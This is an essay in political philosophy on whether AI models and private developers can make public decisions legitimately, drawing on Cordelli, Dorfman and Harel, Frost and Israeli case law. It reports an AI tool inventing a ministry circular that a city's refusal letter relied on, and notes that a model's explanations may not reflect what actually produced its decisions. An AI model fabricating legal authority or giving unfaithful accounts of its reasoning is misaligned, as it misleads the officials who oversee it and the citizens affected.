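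A regulator deciding whether an advanced model is safe to release may lack the expertise to check the developer's tests itself. It could hire a rival developer to check them, and the rival would have a strong incentive to find mistakes. But if the two companies disagreed about the danger and none of the regulator's staff could follow the argument, the officials would have to choose which company to believe, and they would be signing a decision that a company had made.

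## When an AI system makes the public decision

Officials can also end up signing a machine's decision. The education department of the Israeli city of Ramat Gan refused to provide a disabled boy with transport from his father's home to his school. The department had drafted its refusal letter with an AI tool, which made up the Ministry of Education circular that the letter relied on, as law.co.il's *Israeli Supreme Court Imposes Duties on Organizations Using AI* (2026) explains. On the father's appeal, the Israeli Supreme Court did not object to the use of AI as such, but held that the city should have checked what the tool produced.

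Checking would have caught this mistake. But even if the circular had been real and the refusal correct, Dorfman and Harel would ask whether anyone had refused the father in the public's name.

### The argument from authorship

In *Why Not Artificial Intelligence?* (2024), a chapter of *Reclaiming the Public*, Dorfman and Harel argue that an algorithm cannot make a decision in citizens' name, even if a public body deploys it. Harel and Gadi Perl make a similar argument in a 2024 article, which Duus-Otterstrom and Herlin-Karnell summarize in *Introduction to the Special Issue* (2024).

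The chapter adds to Harel and Perl's account of representation that citizens author a decision only if they can openly discuss and debate it. They must be able to see how it came about, take part in making it, and challenge it. Algorithms often don't meet these conditions. A judge who sends a man to prison can tell him why. Harel and Perl accept that an algorithm might make better decisions than the judge, but they say it cannot give an adequate account of its reasons. They conclude that the algorithm, not the public, is the agent responsible for the decision.

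Greater accuracy would not help. In Isaac Asimov's story *Franchise*, a computer questions one man and uses his answers to work out how an election would have gone, so no election is held. Even if the computer were always right, the citizens would not have elected anyone.

Harel and Perl's conclusion makes more sense as a claim about authorship than about responsibility. It sounds odd to call an algorithm responsible for anything, since nobody can punish or shame it, and the court in the Ramat Gan case stressed that a public body remains responsible for what it sends out, whatever tools it uses. But a public body can be responsible for a decision without being its author, just as a man may have to pay when his dog bites a neighbor, even though the dog did not act in his name.

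The chapter calls the failure structural, meaning it will not disappear as the technology matures. But Dorfman and Harel object to AI only for certain policies and decisions, so a government may presumably use it to forecast the weather.

### Can a model join a practice?

Human officials cannot always explain their decisions either, but they can defer to a shared practice that politicians guide. A model would have to be able to defer in the same way.

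Frost (2024), in *The Impoverished Publicness of Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues that machine learning models cannot. She starts from the republican idea that people are free only if they control those who hold power over them, but her picture of a good bureaucracy is close to Dorfman and Harel's. Officials learn much of their job by doing it together and criticizing one another's judgments. They acquire what the philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge, a skill that nobody can fully write down. Legislators hold hearings and set budgets, and officials in turn tell them about problems they had not noticed.

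The models Frost has in mind find patterns in data and use them to sort people. In 2013 the Dutch authorities introduced one to look for fraud in applications for childcare benefits. They automatically approved applications with low risk scores. If an application had a high score, they suspended payments at once and an official reviewed the file, but nobody told the official why the score was high. Critics mostly attacked the system for giving higher scores to people who were not Dutch. Frost thinks it would have been troubling even without this discrimination. The question of which applicants deserve suspicion has no single correct answer, so officials and politicians have to work one out together, and they had not done so.

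If she is right, it may be unclear what an accurate decision would be. In 2016 Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced a tool that predicts whether a child will enter foster care within two years of an investigation. The county can count how often the predictions come true, but it can't use counts to determine which families ought to be investigated, since that depends on what people think neglect is.

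Frost also argues that making models fair and easy to interpret would not solve the problem, because their criteria still would not come from discussion with anyone. But her two examples do not establish this, since people chose what to predict in Pennsylvania and what to tell the reviewers in the Netherlands, and they could have debated both choices in public.

### Statutes, formulas and lotteries

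An office might defend its model by comparing it to a statute. Clerks apply a statute to thousands of people whom no legislator has heard of, and their decisions still count as public. On this view, decisions made by a model that officials have properly adopted should count as public too.

Suppose a legislature gives every household $400 a month and takes away 50 cents for each dollar the household earns. If a machine does the arithmetic, the result is still the legislature's decision, because the legislature chose both numbers. Anyone can argue that they are too low or too high. When officials adopt a learned model, they choose its purpose and perhaps its instructions. But nobody chooses all the features that lead it to treat claimants differently, so to a large extent the officials have approved whatever it turns out to do.

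A decision can be public even if nobody can foresee or explain its result. Suppose a legislature gives out 100 apartments by lottery among 1,000 equally needy families. No official could tell a family why it lost, but the decision would be public because the legislature chose to use a lottery. The lottery does not depend on any view of who deserves an apartment. But when a model decides whether a brother who sleeps on the sofa three nights a week belongs to a household, it settles a question about what people are owed, and no public body has adopted the answer. The Kantian argument is therefore weak where public rules already settle a case and much stronger where a model has to fill a gap in them.

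### What current models change

Frost's examples are systems that produced scores, but a language model in 2026 can read a claimant's letter, apply written guidance to it, explain the result, and reconsider when the claimant points out something it missed. An official can argue with it about a hard case. American law generally requires officials who deny benefits to explain why, according to a report quoted in *Public Constitutional AI*, and a model can now write that explanation.

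The explanation an AI system gives for a decision may not describe what produced it, and researchers cannot yet reliably check whether it does. According to law.co.il, the Israeli court also warned that the more professional and well reasoned an answer looks, the harder it is for an ordinary person to spot its flaws. But officials also rationalize their decisions, and an appeal tribunal usually asks whether the stated reasons support the result, without investigating what the official was thinking. So if Dorfman and Harel call the failure structural because algorithms cannot give reasons, current models have weakened their case considerably. If they mean that the wrong kind of thing is deciding, better explanations are irrelevant, but they still have to explain why a model cannot defer.

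In one respect, a model might defer to a minister better than a civil servant would. If the minister rewrote the guidance on households, the model could apply the new version to every claim the next morning. Civil servants might take months to adjust, and some might quietly keep using the old version.

But guidance cannot cover every case, and where it doesn't, the model has to rely on what seems sensible given its training, much like Dorfman and Harel's private warden. A department could reduce this problem by giving the model a record of the department's past decisions and having it consult officials about new problems. The model would then draw on a shared view that it did not invent, which looks much like deference.

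Following a minister is also different from deferring to the public. Frost values professional officials partly because they can restrain self-interested politicians. A minister who wanted to cut off claimants in districts that had voted against her would need many officials to cooperate, and some would refuse or talk to a journalist. With an obedient model, she might only have to change the instructions. Developers can train a model to refuse such instructions, but then the developers decide which of a minister's instructions it will refuse.

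Goran Duus-Otterstrom and Andrei Poama (2023) make a more general objection, though they discuss prisons rather than AI. One complaint about private prisons is that elected politicians have too little control over them, and another is that they cannot condemn offenders in the public's name. Duus-Otterstrom and Poama argue that both complaints count just as much against public prisons (as reported by Duus-Otterstrom and Herlin-Karnell). Complaints about AI models could likewise apply to human officials. If a model's decision is not public because no politician guided it, then many decisions by guards, caseworkers and tax inspectors seem not to be public either.

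Frost accepts that real bureaucracies often fall short of her ideal. She argues that officials still have the potential to work together in the right way, and that relying on models undermines this potential. This is a good reason not to hand a whole department over to a model, but a less convincing reason not to let a model decide a single case. A woman whose overworked caseworker spent two minutes on her file gains little from the fact that he could have discussed it with his colleagues.

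### Advising, drafting and deciding

These objections matter most when the model itself makes the decision, rather than advising an official or drafting a decision for her approval. Justice Gila Kanfi-Steinitz draws a similar distinction in a separate opinion in *Nevo Ben Cohen v. Ramat Gan Municipality* (2026). Israeli law does not let a public authority delegate its discretion without explicit authorization. She says that an authority may use AI for assistance, as it might use a calculator or a database, but that transferring the decision itself may amount to prohibited delegation. She also cites scholars who argue that such a transfer implicitly delegates decisions to the private suppliers that developed the system.

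When a model only advises, for example by finding the relevant rules or summarizing a long file, the official still decides, provided that she could have reached a different conclusion. A system's name does not reliably show whether she could. The Dutch office used a risk score, which sounds like advice, to stop people's payments before any official had looked at their files. In Allegheny County, a high enough score automatically opened an investigation, so a family had to answer officials' questions even though no official had chosen to investigate. Officials still decided what to do about the family afterward.

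Cases in which an AI system drafts decisions for an official to approve are harder to classify. Suppose an official approves 400 drafts in an eight-hour day, which gives her 72 seconds for each. She can check the names and the sums, but she has little time to consider whether someone's brother counts as part of the household. Her signature makes the department answerable for the decision, even though she didn't make the judgment herself.

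Papers that ministers sign without reading still count as public decisions because the officials who wrote them were already taking part in the shared practice. The minister's signature does not have to turn a private judgment into a public one. When a model writes the draft, the approving official has to supply whatever makes the decision public, and she cannot do that in 72 seconds.

Kanfi-Steinitz therefore rejects human supervision that is merely formal. She points to research on automation bias, the tendency of people to trust a system's output instead of using their own judgment, and to evidence that some people irrationally resist even good advice from a system. Supervisors need to understand the system's limits and have the competence and authority to reject its recommendations. They may also need to keep comparing its output with human decisions in similar cases.

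Bulk approval can still be legitimate when an official approves a rule rather than a batch of letters. If she has considered brothers who stay three nights a week and decided that they do not belong to the household, a model can apply her rule to 5,000 claimants. But the model also has to identify the claims that the rule does not fit. If it misses an unusual case, it will not refer the case to her, and she may never learn that she had a decision to make.

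### What a developer adds through training

If Dorfman and Harel are right, a developer cannot solve the problem by signing a better contract or being more public-spirited. Even under the strictest version of the housing contract, the model's decisions on claims it handled by itself would not be public decisions, at least where the claims called for judgment. The same would be true if the department had built the model without any company's help, so the argument is about machines as well as private power.

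A private developer adds its own difficulty. Suppose a company has trained its model to guard against manipulation because users often try to trick it with sad stories. A housing department then uses the model to assess claims. A widow writes a desperate letter explaining why she missed a deadline, and the model gives it slightly less weight than a caseworker would have. The company did not consider housing claims when it trained the model, and the department does not know about the training. The training affects every claim the model handles, in every department that uses it, while a suspicious caseworker would affect only her own files.

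The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha warns that putting law into software shifts value judgments to an opaque class of developers and takes nearly all discretion from the officials who deal with the public, according to a Progressive Post review of her 2025 book.

*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) proposes treating firms that make such choices as agents of the public. Their choices can advance or harm the public's interests, and the public sees the results but not the compromises behind them. This is a good reason to demand disclosure, but the paper uses "agent" in a much weaker sense than Cordelli does. A firm can secretly affect people's interests without anyone having authorized it to act for them. The paper adds that laws against discrimination make private decision-makers the public's agents for certain purposes, but by that reasoning every landlord subject to those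 laws would be a public agent.

A department can reduce the developer's influence by testing the model on old cases and adjusting its behavior. Kanfi-Steinitz suggests that the authority's involvement may have to begin while developers are designing and training the system. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) would go further by placing binding public-law limits on the rulebooks that companies write for their models and giving the people affected ways to contest those rules. These measures would reveal more of the developer's choices, but they would work best for choices that someone thought to write down, and the widow's case did not involve such a choice.

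They also depend on officials who can tell when the model is wrong. Frost worries that officials will lose this skill if they spend their days reviewing unexplained results. After ten years, most of a housing department's staff might have learned what counts as a household by reading the model's decisions. They could still argue about hard cases and defer to a shared view, but much of that view would have come from a company's choices about how to train the model.

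## When public institutions are flawed or do not reach everyone affected

A housing department whose staff learned to judge cases from a company's AI model is a rather poor public institution, and many real ones are worse. Some inspectors take bribes, some legislatures ignore large parts of the population, and most voters know little about what officials do in their name. The Kantian arguments can therefore look unfair, since they seem to compare real companies with idealized states.

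Volokh complains that both books he reviews give the public sector every benefit of the doubt but are consistently skeptical of the private sector. He says that if a government is legitimate only when its officials have a selfless ethos and its legislators sincerely try to agree, we should be just as imaginative about what contractors could become. People who favor corporate authority can make the reverse mistake by comparing an imagined wise and careful developer with the actual US Congress.

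### Cat-lovers and dog-lovers

Harel raises a related objection to Cordelli. In an example from *The Kantian case against democracy* that Volokh describes, cat-lovers and dog-lovers compete for office. Each faction wants power and wealth for itself, not the public good, and oppresses the other whenever it governs. Suppose the cat-lovers win 52 percent of the vote and put a heavy tax on dogs to pay for cat hospitals. The count was honest and every dog-lover had a vote, yet the dog-lovers now live under rules the cat-lovers made for their own purposes, much as they would under a private master. Harel concludes that democratic authorization is not enough for Kantian legitimacy. He also argues that it is unnecessary and may even do harm.

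Kant might have sympathized. In *Perpetual Peace* he called democracy, meaning direct rule by the whole people, necessarily a despotism, because some people would act against a dissenter while claiming to be everyone. He would also have limited the vote to men of a certain economic standing, according to *Kant and Democracy* (2025), on the American Philosophical Association's blog. He did agree with Rousseau that a law is legitimate only if everyone could in principle consent to it, as *Why Does Kant Think that Democracy Is Necessarily Despotic?* (2023) points out. But being elected might be neither necessary nor sufficient to pass that test. *Democratic Law in the State of Nature* (2026), on the same blog, takes the opposite view from Harel's, arguing that legal rights "either are democratic, or they are not rights at all."

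Cordelli grants that a majority's will can look like a mere sum of private wills. According to Volokh, she answers that people in a state of nature already have reason, based on their own freedom, to treat democratic procedures as authoritative, which means taking the result as a reason to comply whatever they think of it. On this view, a dog-lover who pays the tax is following a procedure she had her own reason to accept, not submitting to the cat-lovers.

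This works only as long as she has that reason, and cat-lovers take it away when they use every victory to oppress her. Cordelli therefore adds conditions. Citizens should not vote for purposes that contradict equal freedom, such as making gay sex a crime or denying people basic welfare. They should offer one another reasons, and nobody should belong to a permanent minority. So Cordelli and Harel agree that counting votes is not enough.

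Volokh doubts that the United States comes close to meeting these conditions. Writing at the beginning of Donald Trump's second term, he said that each half of the country thought the other half was evil and acting in bad faith. Somebody also has to judge whether a majority has met the conditions. Stilz worries that Cordelli's theory leaves too much room for rule by people who are wiser than others about justice, and a developer might offer to take that role.

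But Harel's example helps the developer less than it might hope, because even if the cat-lovers' government has no authority over the dog-lovers, it does not follow that somebody else has it. Similarly, if a referee has taken a bribe, the players may have no reason to respect his decisions, but an honest spectator's decisions still don't count, so the players need a new referee.

### A poor government and a careful firm

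People cannot always wait for a new public institution to settle their disputes. Volokh says that if public and private bodies both fall short, we are choosing between two kinds of illegitimacy, and that Cordelli's framework gives us no way to judge which is worse.

Cordelli replies in *The Privatized State* that legitimacy comes in degrees because it has several parts. A government should secure people's basic rights, its laws should have democratic authorization, and its officials should carry out the people's shared will rather than their own or a donor's. She ranks a government that respects human rights and has democratic authorization above one that lacks either, even if the first government's officials are thoroughly alienated from their common work and the second's are devoted.

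Cordelli would judge governments by institutional benchmarks that include civil servants' tenure, the level of corruption, whether officials' education gives them an ethos of public service, and whether procedures connect officials with elected politicians and the public. She thinks any developed liberal democracy could meet these benchmarks, and that one that met them while respecting human rights and fair democratic authorization would be fully legitimate. Volokh replies that this shows only that governments can achieve some legitimacy. It doesn't show that any particular government has enough, or that a contractor working under good safeguards would have less than a government we could realistically get.

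Cordelli's ranking does settle some cases. Suppose a country's medicines agency must approve AI models that prescribe drugs. The government won a fair election and the courts protect basic rights, but a third of the agency's inspectors got their jobs through relatives in the ministry. A developer offers to take over the approvals. Its staff are honest, well trained and devoted to patients. The developer does better on corruption and ethos, but nobody elected it or anyone who controls it. Cordelli compares governments only with one another, but if her ranking extends to companies, the agency ranks higher.

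She says little about why authorization should count for more than devotion. One reason might be that authorization lets voters repair other failures, since they can elect a government that dismisses the cousins. The developer's honesty gives them no similar power over the developer. This fits Cordelli's view that the faults of public administration are "potentially tractable" while those of privatization are not. Lillian Cicerchia draws the same contrast in *Democracy Is the Answer to Privatization*, her review of the book for Catalyst. But whether voters can clean up an agency is an empirical question, and in some countries they have tried for decades with limited success.

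The ranking is less helpful when a government is much worse. Suppose the cat-lovers imprison dog-loving journalists and cancel the next election. Their government now lacks both authorization and respect for rights. A careful company lacks only authorization, so by Cordelli's own measures it seems to rank higher. She allows that a ruler without democratic authorization may have provisional legitimacy if democracy is not feasible in the short term or if undemocratic rule is necessary to reach it. She is thinking of states, but it is hard to see why a company that kept hospitals safe in a collapsed country could never qualify.

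A Kantian can accept this without accepting the argument from competence. The company would have to be working toward public rule, and its permission would end when public rule became possible. Most leading developers, however, operate in countries where people already vote.

### People whom no single state represents

If the United States nationalized a leading AI developer, American voters could replace the people who decide how much danger a new model may pose to others. A nurse in Nairobi could not, even though an attacker could use the model to shut down her hospital too. From her point of view, the decision would have passed from one group of foreigners to another. She might even prefer to leave it with the company, because the company has no army.

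A license from the U.S. government would have the same limit. It could make the developer answerable to Americans through their government, but Americans cannot authorize anyone to decide on behalf of Kenyans. Cordelli compares keeping a privatized system for its good results to keeping a colonial order in power just because it is benevolent. The comparison applies at least as well to a well-meaning foreign government as to a company.

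This objection does not apply to every decision with effects abroad. If American regulators forbid the release of a model, a Kenyan business that hoped to use it loses an option but not a right, since each country may regulate what companies do on its own territory. The objection does apply when a decision in one country effectively settles how much risk people elsewhere must bear, or whether they may use a service that has become as necessary as a road.

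Kantians can offer these people some public authority of their own. Kenya's parliament can decide which models its hospitals may use, what tests a developer must pass before selling there, and who pays when a model harms a patient. A foreign developer that does business in Kenya has to obey those laws, even if its own safety rules are better. This remedy is weakest against dangers from abroad, because a law about Kenyan hospitals cannot stop an attacker in a country with laxer rules. A developer can also refuse to serve a small market whose laws it dislikes.

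States could deal with such risks by treaty. Erman and Furendal describe how public authority can pass between levels of government. The citizens of the European Union elect its parliament directly, while their national governments appoint the members of its executive, the European Commission. Several states could similarly create a body to set limits on dangerous models, and each could make those limits part of its own law. A developer might then carry out tests for that body under a mandate from all those states. Existing arrangements are much looser. For example, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, a statement about AI that Erman and Furendal count as soft regulation.

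Waldron's argument is about neighbors whose claims are bound to collide, but a model that can help someone in one country attack a hospital in another brings distant people's claims into conflict too. This suggests that states may have a duty to create shared institutions for the risks they impose on one another, though they would not need a world government.

Kant thought that rights between states remain provisional until states join in some lawful union. But he feared that a single world state would become a despotism, so he proposed a league that its members could leave. This league looks uncomfortably like a private association. A treaty on AI would likewise leave out any state that refused to sign and everyone living in it. It would also represent a group poorly if the group's opponents signed on its behalf. Erman and Furendal note that even in democracies, citizens find it hard to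 follow or influence decisions made several levels above their daily lives. Kantians can say what would improve the nurse's position, but they have no complete account of how everyone on Earth could authorize a decision about AI.

### What a private controller owes in the meantime

Until such institutions exist, developers will keep making decisions that public authorities ought to make. Cordelli doesn't discuss AI, but her account of what private people should do in a state that has already privatized too much is a useful guide.

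Cordelli starts with philanthropists. When a government underfunds its schools, the rich pay less tax than they should and can still buy a good education for their own children. She argues that much of what they later give away was never fully theirs, so giving it is closer to repaying a debt than to generosity. If you borrow someone's bicycle, you can't return a rare book instead just because you prefer books. Similarly, up to a threshold, donors should not choose causes based on what they personally care about.

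Cordelli calls this duty provisional. Poor people need the money to be independent, but getting it from a donor makes them depend on the donor's choices. Philanthropists should therefore give in a way that helps make philanthropy unnecessary, and public institutions should eventually take over.

In her reply to critics, Cordelli makes a similar argument about private actors in general, including those that provide public services. Kant thought that people in a state of nature may provisionally claim rights and use force if they do so in a way compatible with creating public law. Cordelli argues that private organizations in a privatized state have the same kind of temporary permission, but only while they are committed to ending the privatized state.

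The bicycle argument does not apply directly to a developer that rightfully owns its model. Cordelli also denies that people owe repayment merely because they benefit from an injustice, since scholars who write books about injustice benefit from it without owing repayment. But she thinks some ways of benefiting help cause the wrong. A developer that lobbied against safety laws, and then set its own rules because there were no such laws, would owe repayment for this reason.

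Other developers still have the natural duty of justice to help create missing institutions. Even a developer that owns its model does not own other people's safety or their freedom to deal with one another, so when it decides about these things, it is somewhat like a person deciding what to do with a borrowed bicycle.

A developer should limit its own discretion over decisions such as whom to help first. Say it has a model that finds security flaws, and enough staff to help 200 hospitals this year. Its founders want to start with children's hospitals in their own city, and its sales team wants to start with customers. If a health ministry has a public ranking of the hospitals most at risk, the developer should use that instead. If not, it should ask several public bodies for advice, publish a rule that doesn't depend on its own preferences, and stick to it. It can still set its prices and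 design its products as it likes.

A temporary controller should also prefer decisions that a public body could later reverse. If a developer first gives a dangerous ability to a few testers, a legislature can later widen or narrow the group, but once the developer has published the model for download, nobody can recall the copies. Caution can also have irreversible effects, since a patient may die while a useful model is withheld. Reversibility therefore can't be an absolute rule, but it gives a developer reason to avoid permanent charters and long exclusive contracts, and to keep the records that a regulator would need to reconsider the developer's choices.

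Above all, the developer should make itself replaceable. It could teach public evaluators to run its tests without its help, share its methods with regulators in countries that have no leading developer, and stop hiring away the few experts those regulators have. It should support laws that would take decisions away from it, even if they cost it money. The regulator's funding should come from a tax or fee that the developer cannot withhold, because an agency that relied on the developer's gifts would be like the poor person who relies on a donor.

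Cordelli concedes, in a passage that Icardi quotes, that fulfilling such duties may end up "legitimizing the role of private agents as appropriate political organs." Icardi adds that it seems contradictory to ask private bodies to act as if they were legitimate when Cordelli thinks they cannot be. Cordelli replies that a temporary permission to act is not full legitimacy. This removes the contradiction but not the practical danger, because people will feel less urgency about replacing a developer as its behavior improves.

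Outsiders could guard against this by tracking which powers the developer gives up, much as Cordelli judges governments by benchmarks. After three years, for example, they could check whether a regulator can run a test that only the company could run before, and whether any decision has passed to a public body. If not, they have little reason to believe the developer's talk of a transition, even if its decisions have been good.

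### Why good conduct creates no duty to obey

Someone who repays a debt does not gain authority over the person she repays. Likewise, if a developer owes it to others to use its control carefully and to prepare for a handover, doing so does not oblige them to obey it.

Cordelli imagines a stranger called Stuart who walks up to you in the street and claims the right to decide whether you are entitled to public reimbursement for surgery. He may mean well, judge correctly and be willing to explain his decisions, but none of this gives him the standing to make them. You still have no reason to treat his answer as settling what you are owed.

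People may still have good reason to do what a temporary controller asks, as the sailor does with the old pilot. Cordelli likewise holds that people can have compelling reasons to comply with the laws of a government that is not fully legitimate, such as the need for order to build democratic institutions, without owing that government obedience.

A temporary controller also may not decide whether public officials are good enough to take over. This is harder to accept when the officials are Harel's cat-lovers, who would use a model to hunt down dog-lovers. A developer may refuse to give them the model, since nobody has to become an accomplice to persecution. But if a government is merely slow, clumsy and less expert than the company, it may still set the safety rules itself. A developer that refused to follow its lawful rules until the government improved would be judging its own case, and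 could delay indefinitely by asking for further improvements.
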